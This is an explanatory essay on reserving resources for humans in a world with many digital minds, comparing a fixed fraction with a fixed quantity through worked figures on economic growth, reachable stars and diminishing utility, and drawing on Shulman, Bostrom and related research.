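# Reserving resources for humans among digital minds: a fixed fraction or a fixed quantity

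## The problem and the two guarantees

A digital mind runs on computer hardware and has interests that count morally for its own sake. It might be an artificial intelligence trained from scratch or an emulation of a particular human brain. Computers copy software quickly and exactly, so a society with digital minds could soon have far more of them than biological humans. Giving every mind an equal share of resources would then leave humans with almost nothing. One answer is to set resources aside for humans in advance, however many digital minds there turn out to be. The reserve could be a fixed fraction, meaning a constant percentage of all resources, or a fixed quantity, meaning a constant amount.

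### Copying

Nobody has shown that digital minds exist. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) describes them as "largely hypothetical" for now. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, most of them researchers on digital minds, AI or philosophy. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare roughly as high as a typical human's or higher. The median respondent put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the chance that someone will have created one at 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans toward people who already take the idea seriously.

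The worry about the number of digital minds applies whenever they arrive. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from the fact that anyone with the hardware can make an exact copy of software. A copy of an adult mind needs no pregnancy or upbringing and can start work at once. As long as copies earn more than their hardware costs, somebody has a reason to buy more hardware and make more of them. Their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries, and it would keep growing until some other limit, such as energy or raw materials, stopped it.

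The first jump could be sudden. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey pointed out that a company able to create one digital mind will therefore probably own enough hardware to run thousands or millions. The survey also asked how long after the first digital mind the digital population would match humans in its total capacity to be benefited or harmed, assuming the first was a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median answers were five years to match a billion humans and ten years to match a trillion. A minority expected a much slower rise, which raised the mean for a trillion to almost 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

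Shiller is more cautious because he expects firms to build digital minds where customers want them, not wherever there is capacity to run them. His median estimate for 2035 is about 250 million. His optimistic projection for 2050 is about 280 billion, assuming that only 0.1% of AI computing power runs digital minds. It is also unclear what counts as one mind. One model on one cluster of chips might maintain a hundred virtual friendships at once. Shiller would count a hundred minds, because he counts from the users' perspective, but someone else could reasonably count one.

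### Why equal shares fail

A pool of 80 trillion dollars a year, divided equally among 8 billion humans, pays each of them 10,000 dollars. If 800 billion digital minds acquire the same claim and the pool stays the same size, each of the 808 billion claimants receives about 99 dollars a year, or 27 cents a day. Humans' combined share falls from the whole pool to just under 1% of it.

Dilution is the fall in each equal share when claimants multiply faster than resources. If a pool P is divided equally among H humans and D digital minds, each receives P/(H + D). Once there are 100 digital minds for every human, the pool would have to be 101 times its original size to keep the payment at 10,000 dollars, which takes about 156 years at 3% growth a year. A digital population that starts equal in size to the human population and doubles every year grows a hundredfold in less than seven years.

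Shulman and Bostrom make the argument about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody that is often proposed as an answer to unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans do, and reproduce fast, an equal payment must fall below what a human needs to survive, toward what a digital mind needs to run. The amount a digital mind needs may be very low. According to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the human brain runs on 20 watts. A digital mind on hardware as efficient as the brain would use about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, or 18 dollars' worth of electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Leaving aside the cost of the hardware, which could be large, such a mind could live on 99 dollars, which is too little to keep a human alive.

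Dividing resources by benefit instead of by head leaves humans with even less. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the money that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year, so a fund that aimed to do the most good with each dollar would send nearly all of it to digital minds. They call a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can a super-beneficiary. A digital mind might be one because it costs little to sustain, because it thinks thousands of times faster than a person and so lives more subjective years per dollar, or because its pleasures last longer and are more intense.

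Shulman and Bostrom also list fast reproduction among these routes. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for the research group Arb Research, correctly points out that being numerous does not make minds efficient. A trillion minds that each use resources exactly as well as a human does are not super-beneficiaries. This correction makes the dilution problem more robust, because the 99-dollar payment follows from the head count alone, whether or not super-beneficiaries are possible.

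The same post raises a deeper objection: equal concern need not mean equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits that other citizens cannot claim, and few people consider this discriminatory, so a state could pay humans more than digital minds because humans need more to live. If each human counts as a hundred claimants and there are 800 billion digital minds, humans receive half the pool, or 5,000 dollars each. If the digital minds then multiply by another hundred, to 80 trillion, the human payment falls back to 99 dollars. Weighting by need therefore delays dilution by one round of copying. To stop dilution, the weight would have to rise with every increase in the digital population, which would make the rule a reserved share no longer based on need.

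None of this happens automatically. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that digital people will by default have no legally protected rights. A society could also let them own property and make contracts without giving them a claim on a common fund, so that their claims would not dilute those of humans. Humans would still need income, however, and wages are a poor source. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work, and finds that labour's share of output converges to zero. People who own capital may do very well in such an economy, but whether everyone else needs a guarantee would still be a question.

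Another response is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, and suggest that any society would then regulate reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond for each child's upkeep or by issuing permits on a quota. If that would be fair to humans, similar limits could be fair to digital minds. Some such limit is needed wherever each new mind draws on a common pool, because the population then tends to grow until resources run short. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, attributes this growth to selection for the minds that reproduce most. But limits on copying are demanding to enforce. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think that society would have to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such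 minds, including privately owned computers. Reserving a share for humans requires less oversight, since they keep it even if nobody knows how many digital minds there are.

### Fraction and quantity

The base, R, is the total to be divided. Under a fixed fraction, humans receive f × R, where f is a constant such as 1% or 0.01%, so the amount they receive rises and falls with the base. Under a fixed quantity, humans receive a constant amount, Q, so their percentage, Q/R, falls as the base grows and rises as it shrinks. If the base falls below Q, the guarantee cannot be met in full. Both guarantees are claims renewed every period, not one-off grants of assets.

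Neither formula includes the number of digital minds. Another trillion copies may change R, because they work and produce, but they have no claim to the human part. They dilute only the shares of the digital minds, who divide what is left. The reserved part may be a tiny percentage of the total and still satisfy its holders. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a split of 99.99% to 0.01%.

Both guarantees leave open whether the promise goes to humans as a group or to each human. This gives four cases, where H is the number of humans.

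| Guarantee | Humans together get | Each human gets | If the human population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction f for the group | fR | fR/H | Same total, half as much each |
| Fraction p for each person | pHR | pR | Double the total, same for each |
| Quantity Q for the group | Q | Q/H | Same total, half as much each |
| Quantity q for each person | qH | q | Double the total, same for each |

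Suppose Q is 100 trillion dollars a year, or 12,500 dollars for each of 8 billion people. If the human population grows to 16 billion, a group guarantee pays each person 6,250 dollars, so humans bear the cost of their own population growth. A guarantee of 12,500 dollars per person would instead cost 200 trillion dollars a year, and the additional 100 trillion would reduce what digital minds receive.

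Human numbers change slowly compared with digital ones, but the change matters over centuries, even if it may look minor over a few decades. A human population that grows at 1% a year doubles about every 70 years, so under a group fraction each person gains only if the base grows faster than 1% a year. Under a per-person fraction p, the total fraction reserved for humans rises with every birth, and the guarantee becomes impossible to honour once there are more than 1/p people.

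Bostrom and Shulman's suggestions fall into different cells of the table. They list some minimum levels that humanity might claim if things go well, and think the case grows weaker as the levels rise. The most modest is that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, which is a quantity per person, described by what it buys. The next is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person. The last is that "incumbent humanity" should control a significant fraction, for example 10%, of all accessible natural resources and wealth. A quadrillionth each for 8 billion people adds up to 0.0008% of the total, while an even split of 10% would give each of them 12,500 times as much. Shares of a quadrillionth would not add up to 10% until there were 100 trillion people.

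The word "incumbent" also limits the guarantee to humans alive at the start, so no one can be added to the list of beneficiaries. A guarantee to humans in general would leave the list open, which is manageable as long as "human" means a biological human. But if people can upload themselves and uploads keep their human entitlement, copying can multiply the number of people entitled to a share, and the per-person guarantees fail in the same way as equal shares did.

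### What to count

A percentage means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. The most familiar base is yearly output, which statisticians already estimate and which humans could draw on as an income. Another is wealth, a stock whose size depends on market prices that can double or halve without any change in what people own. Using land, energy or matter as the base avoids this problem. The widest base is everything that civilisation could ever reach, including other stars.

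Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) examine part of this choice for a basic income in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They argue that a payment fixed in nominal dollars would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, so they consider tying it either to aggregate output (or disposable income) or to the total stock of capital. They compare basic income with universal basic capital, which gives each person a right to a share of capital income. This right needs no index because it moves with the capital stock automatically.

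In the model of an economy where AI can do every essential task, output and physical capital grow at the same rate in the long run, so a fraction of one keeps pace with a fraction of the other. Before then, fractions of different bases grow at different rates, because capital's share of income rises toward 100%. If capital earns 40% of all income at the start and labour earns 60%, a guarantee of 1% of capital income rises from 0.4% of total income to nearly 1%, while a guarantee of 1% of wages starts at 0.6% and falls toward zero.

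What the base includes can matter as much as what kind of base it is. Growiec and colleagues also describe a dual economy in which advanced AI systems own and accumulate capital alongside humans, and the human-owned share of the whole shrinks toward zero. If the base is what humans own or tax, a fixed fraction of it also shrinks toward zero as a share of the economy. Bostrom and Shulman note that the great majority of future resources, even within the Solar System, lie off the Earth, where present territorial and property arrangements offer no stable framework. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A guarantee of 0.01% of solar energy is therefore about two billion times larger if the base is all the light the Sun gives off than if it is only the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

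A fixed quantity needs a unit, just as a fraction needs a base. Money is the simplest, but the drafters must then choose between a nominal sum, which loses value to inflation, and a sum adjusted to keep its purchasing power. They could instead promise goods and services, such as housing, food, medical care or a set number of hours of a doctor's time. Or they could promise physical resources, measured in hectares, tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and let the humans decide how to use them. Over time, the values of these guarantees can diverge widely. If technology gets more out of each kilowatt-hour, a person entitled to a fixed supply of energy benefits, while a person entitled to a fixed basket of goods gets the same basket and the supplier keeps the savings.

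### The crossover size

The two guarantees give humans the same amount when fR = Q, and so when the base is

R = Q/f.

Call this the crossover size. Below it the fixed quantity is worth more to humans, and above it the fixed fraction is.

Suppose Q is 100 trillion inflation-adjusted dollars a year, roughly today's world output, and f is 0.01% of output. The crossover size is then 10,000 times today's output. Until the economy has grown that much, the fraction gives humans less than they have now. Reaching that size takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 310 years at 3% growth a year.

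Humans receive little under the fraction during this interval. On the first day, 0.01% of world output is 10 billion dollars, or 1.25 dollars per human per year. After a century of 3% growth, output is 19 times as large, and the fraction pays each of 8 billion people 24 dollars a year, compared with 12,500 under the quantity. But the quantity in this example starts out equal to the entire world output, which leaves nothing for digital minds. It falls to 10% of output after the economy grows tenfold and to 1% after it grows a hundredfold. A quantity this large is affordable only after the economy has grown a good deal.

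If output is now R₀ and grows at a yearly rate g, the waiting time for a fraction f is ln(Q/(f × R₀)) / ln(1 + g) years. The table keeps Q at today's output and adds a much faster growth rate, chosen only for illustration.

| Fraction f | Growth needed | Doublings | Years at 3% a year | Years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 3.3 | 78 | 9 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 | 156 | 18 |
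| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 234 | 26 |
| 0.01% | 10,000-fold | 13.3 | 312 | 35 |

Growiec and colleagues think that growth will probably accelerate once AI no longer needs human labour to expand production. Nobody knows by how much, and the growth rate determines whether the crossover for a small fraction comes within one lifetime or after a dozen generations. For people alive at the start, the choice between the two guarantees depends almost entirely on this timing. With a 0.01% share and 3% growth, someone who lives 50 more years would die long before the crossover.

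Human population growth can also move the crossover. If the quantity is guaranteed per person and the fraction is guaranteed to the group, the crossover size is qH/f, so it doubles when the number of humans, H, doubles. If both guarantees are to the group, or both are per person, population growth doesn't change the crossover.

### When the two coincide

If a physical resource is finite, its size is known and claimants hold all of it, a fixed fraction of it is also a fixed quantity. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so guaranteeing humans 0.01% of all land is the same as guaranteeing them 14,900 square kilometres, however many digital minds there are and however rich they become. The same will be true of matter as a whole if civilisation one day reaches everything it can ever reach.

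The equivalence holds only for physical units. Output can keep rising on a fixed stock of land and matter as technology improves, so humans who hold 0.01% of the matter need not receive 0.01% of what the economy produces. They might get less if they use their share for parks and houses while digital minds use theirs for machinery. The equivalence also fails for a stock that gets used up, such as fuel, because a fixed percentage of what is left shrinks as the stock does.

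The choice between the two guarantees therefore matters in two situations. The economy may still be expanding or bringing new resources into use, or the parties to an agreement may not know the total. Suppose they believe the reachable stock is either a million units or a billion, and cannot find out which before they sign. A guarantee of 1% would give humans 10,000 units in the first case and 10 million in the second. A guarantee of 2 million units would be impossible to meet in the first case and would take 0.2% of the total in the second. A guarantee of 10,000 units could be met in either case, but in the second it would give humans a thousandth of what 1% would.

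Bostrom and Shulman's quadrillionth assumes that the accessible universe has no extraterrestrial claimants. If it does, the total to be divided is smaller than assumed. A fixed fraction then reduces what humans and digital minds receive in the same proportion, while a fixed quantity preserves the human amount and takes the whole loss from the digital minds.

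## How a very small fraction could make every human rich

The split of 99.99% to 0.01% comes from Shulman and Bostrom's comparison of three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, whoever has it. By that standard, C is about 99.99% as good as B, since nearly all resources still go to the beings who get the most well-being from them. They add that, from an ordinary human perspective, C may be at least 90% as desirable as A.

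A percentage of desirability can be understood in terms of a gamble. Suppose A is worth 1 to a person and B, under which humans get nothing, is worth 0. If C is worth 0.9, she would rather have C for certain than any gamble between A and B that gives A less than a 90% chance. Someone who expects humans and digital minds to fight over everything, and gives humans a 50% chance of winning, should therefore settle for C, and so should a supporter of the total view who expects the same fight. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it makes sense to give up some chance of both A and B for a greater chance of C, whether from moral doubt, respect for other people's values or political realism. At even odds, humans gain from this bargain as long as C is worth more than half as much as A.

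The 90% figure depends on three premises: digital minds make the economy enormously larger, the benefit humans get from resources levels off as they receive more, and the reserved share reaches humans.

### How large the economy could become

At today's output, 0.01% comes to 1.25 dollars per person a year, so without growth, policy C would be a disaster for humans. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that the world economy would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings, to pay every human 40,000 dollars a year out of 5% of output. To pay the same amount out of 0.01%, it would have to grow by a factor of 24,000 to 38,000, or about 15 doublings.

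World output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. At that pace, 15 doublings would take more than 500 years. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that after the arrival of brain emulations the economy could double every year or even every month. Fifteen doublings would then take 15 years or 15 months. Hanson's figures are a theoretical projection, and the world economy has never grown nearly that fast.

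Carl Shulman gave a physical argument for growth in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Humanity uses about 2,500 watts per person, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries nearly 10,000 times as much power. Capturing 5% to 10% of it would supply about a million watts per person. That power could run 50,000 brains' worth of AI labour for each human, on hardware as efficient as the human brain. At 100 dollars an hour, around the clock, this labour would cost about 44 billion dollars a year. This figure indicates how far the economy is from its physical limits, but it is not a forecast of income, because labour so plentiful would not sell for 100 dollars an hour. The rest of the Solar System offers about two billion times more energy.

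One objection is that decades of better computers have not made growth accelerate. Shulman replies that computers have so far been able to do only a small part of the economy's work. Historically, doubling computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, and he expects this to increase as software takes over more tasks. His argument does not require machines much cleverer than people, because doubling a human workforce roughly doubles output once capital has caught up, and copying digital workers should do the same. Restrictions on building could hold growth back in some countries, but he expects others to permit construction for the profits, as the United Arab Emirates did in Dubai. These replies make a vastly larger economy plausible, but they are much weaker evidence about when it would arrive.

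If humans receive only 0.01% of civilisation's energy, growth on Earth alone might not make them rich. If civilisation captures a million watts per person, each person's share is 100 watts, which is about what a human body runs on and a twenty-fifth of what the average person uses now. That could power five digital assistants but not heat a house. A share this small makes people rich in energy only if it also covers resources beyond the Earth.

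### How many stars are within reach

Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars are reachable, assuming that no other civilisation has claimed them. Their source is Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), which describes a probe that would land in another galaxy, build copies of itself from local materials and send them onward. The part that does the copying would weigh 30 grams. Launching enough probes to begin settling the whole reachable universe would take about six hours of the Sun's energy.

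Armstrong and Sandberg find that the probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. With an average of 100 billion stars per galaxy, that makes between 10¹⁹ and 4 × 10²⁰ stars. The range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ is therefore a cautious reading of its source. Even with the slowest probes, the total would fall to 10¹⁸ only if the average galaxy had fewer than 10 billion stars.

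According to *A Map of the Universe*, a signal travelling at the speed of light will pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, so that is the most anyone could reach. These are about 3% of the stars in the observable universe, because the expansion of space carries the others away too fast. Expansion also shrinks the reachable part by about one part in five billion a year, according to Ord (2020) in *The precipice*, so a century of delay would lose about 0.000002% of it.

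The engineering is far less certain than the astronomy. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything nature does and automate any task they can perform. Without self-replicating machines, humans could not reach most of these stars.

### Testing the 90%

Shulman and Bostrom's one reason for the 90% figure is the astronomical wealth that digital minds would make possible. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this does not explain why a ten-thousandth of that wealth would be nearly as good for humans as all of it. The objection is right, because if well-being rose in proportion to resources, C would be worth 0.01% of A however rich the economy was.

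The post tentatively suggests that the missing step is diminishing marginal utility, where each additional unit of resources benefits a person less than the one before. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had made this step explicit two years earlier, arguing that in a rich enough economy, a small fraction of output can nearly maximize any value that has diminishing returns. Almost everyone accepts that returns diminish, but the 90% figure depends on how quickly they do.

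Let X be the resources each human has under policy A, measured in multiples of a baseline at which well-being is zero. Under C each human has X/10,000. Economists often represent well-being by the logarithm of resources, which makes every doubling equally valuable. C is then worth

ln(X/10,000) / ln X = 1 − 4/log₁₀ X

as a proportion of A. For this to reach 90%, X must be at least 10⁴⁰, a 1 followed by 40 zeros.

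If well-being has a ceiling and equals 1 − 1/x for a person with x times the baseline, the proportion becomes (1 − 10,000/X) / (1 − 1/X), which reaches 90% when X is only about 100,000. This curve probably favors the claim too much, since it gives a person with ten times the baseline 90% of the best possible life. If reaching that level took 10,000 times the baseline, X would have to be about 100 million. A ceiling helps the claim a great deal even when well-being approaches it slowly. If well-being equals 1 − 1/x^0.1, the proportion reaches 90% when X is about 10¹².

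The table roughly compares the energy figures with the energy physically available. The baseline is 100 watts, the power of a human body. The comparison assumes that every star is as bright as the Sun and that civilisation captures about 5% of each star's light.

| Energy available | X under policy A | Multiple of baseline under C | Value of C if well-being is logarithmic | Value of C with the ceiling 1 − 1/x |
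|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on Earth | 10⁴ | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| The Solar System | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁹ | 70% | almost 100% |
| 10¹⁸ stars | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 87% | almost 100% |
| 10²⁰ stars | 2 × 10³³ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 88% | almost 100% |

On the logarithmic curve, using every reachable star would bring C to just under 90%, and reaching 90% would take five million times as many stars. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but correcting for that would barely change the result. Energy is also only a proxy for resources, and better technology could produce more well-being from each watt. Still, 70% or 88% is well above the 50% that humans need at even odds, so the case for the bargain can hold even if the 90% figure is wrong.

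These comparisons all assume the same total. But if humans could keep everything only by never creating digital minds, the total would be smaller. If digital minds made the economy more than 10,000 times larger, 0.01% of it would exceed everything humans could have had without them, and C would be better than A on any curve. This argument fails if AI systems with no interests of their own could do the same work, because humans could then have the larger economy without having to share it.

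### Goods that use a lot of resources

Both curves describe how people benefit from the kinds of things they can buy now. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) finds no obvious answer to what living people could gain from access to astronomical resources. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, but future technology may offer new ways to turn resources into well-being, such as expanding a person's mental powers or extending her life for perhaps billions of subjective years. Bostrom thinks it "by no means clear" that the value of these goods must fall off sharply. If it doesn't, even a 1% chance of living to enjoy them is worth an enormous amount.

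Bostrom's 2003 argument is strongest if benefits keep growing with resources, while the 90% figure holds only if they level off. The forum post points out this tension but rightly finds no outright contradiction, since Bostrom says only that returns might not decline, and the 2020 paper says only that C may be worth 90%. But both possibilities can't be true, so anyone who relies on the 90% figure has to reject the more hopeful one, that benefits to people keep growing with resources.

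Shulman and Bostrom give an example of such a good, the extra subjective years that a digital mind gets from faster hardware. At low speeds the gain is close to linear, so twice the hardware gives about twice the time. Further speed takes disproportionately more resources only as the hardware approaches its technical limits. They note that existing minds that start out slow could benefit from this gain. A human who had uploaded herself presumably could too. Until she came near those limits, a ten-thousandth of the resources would give her about a ten-thousandth of the additional life.

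Someone who keeps a biological body can live only one life at a time, a limit that someone who uploads does not face. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn estimate that the reachable stars could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe. Dividing 0.01% of that among 8 billion people would give each of them enough for about 10²¹ lives. But the smallest stars may burn for ten trillion years, which is only enough time for about 10¹¹ consecutive lives of 80 years. A biological person would therefore run out of time long before running out of resources. This makes the 90% figure much easier to defend for people who stay biological than for those who upload.

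Even for biological people, today's goods are an uncertain guide to the value of greater wealth. The economist Phil Trammell, in a podcast by the research organisation Epoch AI, says that new goods can reverse the relationship between how wealthy people are and how much consumption they would give up for safety. The richest person in 1800 could not buy an antibiotic, so an economist who estimated the value of a greater fortune from the goods on sale that year would have underestimated it.

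### People who always want more

Some people have aims that no finite amount of resources would satisfy. They may want to have as many descendants as possible, want a religion to spread to every galaxy, or want there to be as many happy lives as possible. For them C could be worth little more than 0.01% of A, however well they lived.

Bostrom and colleagues think, however, that a typical person would much rather be sure of controlling her own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They offer no survey evidence, but the preference is plausible. It suggests that most people want security and a good life more than a large share of the universe.

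Policy C also satisfies some unlimited aims without giving anything to the people who hold them. A person who wants as much happiness as possible, no matter who has it, should welcome super-beneficiaries receiving 99.99%. Bostrom and Shulman note that total views value well-being equally whenever and wherever it occurs, so a society could follow those views mainly in distant galaxies in the far future. Someone who wants a monument the size of a galaxy could similarly trade nearby resources for a larger amount far away.

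Neither reply works for a person who wants humans in particular to own as much as possible for as long as possible. C gives her almost nothing she wants. A society might adopt C over her objection, but it could not honestly tell her that she was getting 90% of what she wanted.

### Getting the share to each person

Policy C assigns its 0.01% to humans as a group, so a handful of people could own all of it while most of humanity had nothing. Bostrom and colleagues consider such concentration a real possibility, because income from capital is less evenly spread than wages and superintelligent AI could greatly increase capital's share of income. In the extreme case, one country, company or person would own everything.

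Shulman was more optimistic in the 80,000 Hours interview. Governments already spend a significant part of output, about half in some countries. If wealth rose a hundredfold or more and they kept redistributing the same percentage, people on Earth would on average be hundreds of times richer. This assumes that citizens keep some political influence, or that those in charge are willing to share. Natural resources are unevenly spread. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, compared with two or three in Australia and Canada. Shulman thinks shared rules for space, the oceans and the amount of heat each country may release could even this out, but states would have to agree on them first.

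If the total is large enough, even a very unequal division can make everyone rich, so being left out altogether is a far greater danger than receiving less than others. If humans received 0.01% of the energy captured in the Solar System, an equal split would give each person 200 billion watts. If 1% of people took 99% of the human share, everyone else would still have about 2 billion watts each, nearly a million times what the average person uses today.

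Bostrom and colleagues call a guarantee that generosity never falls to zero "epsilon-magnanimity", after epsilon, the mathematical symbol for a very small positive number. They argue that in an extremely rich world it may matter little whether a wealthy state gives away 0.1%, 1% or 10%, as long as it gives something. They also argue that the benefits should reach everybody. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares the risk that its development goes wrong, so in fairness she should also share the gains if it goes right.

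### Three minimum levels

Bostrom and Shulman's three minimum levels are more specific about how much each person should get. The first, a fantastically good life, is an absolute standard. The other two are fractions: a quadrillionth per person, and 10% for incumbent humanity, which they want broadly distributed.

A quadrillionth for each of 8 billion people adds up to less than a tenth of policy C's 0.01%. How much each person would receive depends on how far civilisation has spread, as the next table shows. The first two rows count all the light, not only the part that solar collectors might capture.

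| Base | A quadrillionth per person | 0.01% for humanity, split equally | 10% for humanity, split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 170 watts | 2,100 watts | 2.1 million watts |
| All the Sun's light | 380 billion watts | 4.8 trillion watts | 4.8 quadrillion watts |
| 10¹⁸ stars | 1,000 stars | 12,500 stars | 12.5 million stars |
| 10²⁰ stars | 100,000 stars | 1.25 million stars | 1.25 billion stars |

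A quadrillionth can be an enormous fortune or barely enough to keep a person alive, depending on the total it is taken from. If civilisation spread no further than the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars by Bostrom's estimate, each person's quadrillionth would be a hundredth of a star.

The cost of the first level depends on what a fantastically good life includes. If a million dollars per person per year is enough, providing it for 8 billion people would cost 8 quadrillion dollars a year, or 80 times today's output. A 10% share would cover that once the economy had grown 800-fold, and a 0.01% share once it had grown 800,000-fold. But Bostrom and Shulman also want everybody to have the option of "posthuman" development. If that means a vastly faster or larger mind, the cost has no obvious upper limit, and the absolute standard becomes almost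 as open-ended as a fraction.

The 90% figure helps explain why Bostrom and Shulman find the case for 10% the weakest of the three. If 0.01% already gives humans at least 90% of the value of having everything, a share a thousand times larger can add at most the remaining 10%. It adds more if well-being is logarithmic in resources. Going from 0.01% to 10% of the Solar System's resources would then raise the value of the human share from 70% to 92% of the value of having everything. The larger share is thus partly insurance against the possibility that human benefit levels off slowly. It also gives humans control over far more of what happens, which some people may want for reasons other than their own comfort.

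Bostrom and Shulman leave open who counts as humanity. They think it is possible that past generations should be equal beneficiaries, since the living could carry out the wishes of the dead or perhaps create replicas of them. They find it very plausible that the dead should get at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of the human allocation. Roughly 100 billion people have died. If a group share were divided equally among the living and the dead, each living person would get less than a tenth of what she would otherwise receive. If everyone who has ever lived instead received a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, the total would be about 0.01% of it, the same share that policy C sets aside.

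## What each guarantee costs digital minds

Under a fixed fraction, digital minds receive (1 − f) × R, so they lose the same percentage, f, whatever the size of the economy. Under a fixed quantity, they receive R − Q, so the percentage they lose is Q/R. That percentage halves each time the economy doubles and tends to zero if growth continues, but it rises if the economy shrinks. The table uses the earlier example of a 0.01% share and a quantity of 100 trillion dollars a year.

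| Economy compared with today | Cost of the fraction | Cost of the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 trillion dollars (0.01%) | 100 trillion dollars (1%) |
| 10,000 times | 100 trillion dollars (0.01%) | 100 trillion dollars (0.01%) |
| 1 million times | 10 quadrillion dollars (0.01%) | 100 trillion dollars (0.0001%) |
| 100 million times | 1 quintillion dollars (0.01%) | 100 trillion dollars (0.000001%) |

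Digital minds as a group therefore do better under the fraction when the economy is below the crossover size and under the quantity when it is above, the reverse of what suits humans. Each of D digital minds gives up fR/D under the fraction or Q/D under the quantity. If their population grows in proportion to the economy, each one's loss stays constant under the fraction and shrinks toward zero under the quantity.

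### Percentages and lives

On the total view, Shulman and Bostrom rate their compromise policy at about 99.99% of the best outcome. They treat the remaining 0.01% as a negligible loss, but it could amount to a vast number of lives. The forum post *How big is the cosmic endowment* reprints a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which civilisation surrounds the reachable stars with solar collectors and uses the power to run emulations of human brains. If each emulation lives for 100 subjective years, there could be at least 10⁵⁸ such lives. A loss of 0.01% would then be at least 10⁵⁴ lives, about 10⁴³ times the number of people who have ever lived.

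Newberry (2021) points out in *How many lives does the future hold?* that Bostrom's figure is the number of lives that could exist, with no allowance for extinction or for a civilisation that never leaves the Earth. He roughly estimates the expected number at 10³⁰. But 0.01% of that is still 10²⁶ lives, so the problem doesn't depend on Bostrom's larger figure.

People who judge the loss by proportion can apply the same test of gambles as before. A supporter of the total view should accept the compromise unless she has more than a 99.99% chance of getting everything. If digital minds fought instead and had a 1% chance of losing, the expected loss would be 10⁵⁶ lives, a hundred times the 10⁵⁴ lives given up for the reserve. Her choice to accept the compromise already takes those 10⁵⁴ lives into account.

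But this only shows that giving up 0.01% is worthwhile to avoid something worse. If humans would settle for less, she has no reason to give up that much. *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, explains that views on which value is proportional to resources are separable, meaning that each portion of resources adds its own value whatever happens elsewhere. On such views, 10⁵⁴ lives are worth as much when they are a ten-thousandth of the future as when they are all of it.

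Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives an example that counts against measuring everything as a percentage of the best possible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone scoring outcomes by percentage would then have had to give a fixed number of lives less than a billionth of their previous weight, which seems absurd.

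Once civilisation spreads beyond the Solar System, reserving a fixed quantity for humans displaces far fewer digital lives than reserving a fixed fraction. If 10²⁰ stars support 10⁵⁸ lives, each star supports 10³⁸. Reserving one star would therefore displace 10³⁸ lives, while reserving 0.01% of the stars would displace 10⁵⁴. One star like the Sun would give each of 8 billion people about 19 trillion times the power that the average person uses now.

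But 10³⁸ lives is also an enormous loss, so the same argument applies to reserving one star. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian who could count on everyone to comply would transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. On this reading, a fixed quantity is only the concession that loses the fewest lives, and a smaller quantity is always better.

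Some people take this as a reason to doubt that value keeps rising in proportion to the number of lives. Forethought notes that views on which it does rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed utopia confined to the Solar System. If value has a ceiling, a civilisation with 10⁵⁸ good lives may be so close to it that losing 10⁵⁴ of them hardly matters. But this holds only if the ceiling applies to the difference our civilisation makes. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, our contribution is a tiny part of the total, and value is again nearly proportional to lives over so small a range.

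### Digital minds at subsistence

Digital minds could remain poor in a very rich economy if copying continues until one more mind earns only what it costs to run. If that cost is s dollars a year, the economy supports (1 − f)R/s digital minds when humans are guaranteed a fixed fraction f, and (R − Q)/s when they are guaranteed a fixed quantity Q. The reserve therefore reduces the number of digital minds by fR/s in the first case and Q/s in the second.

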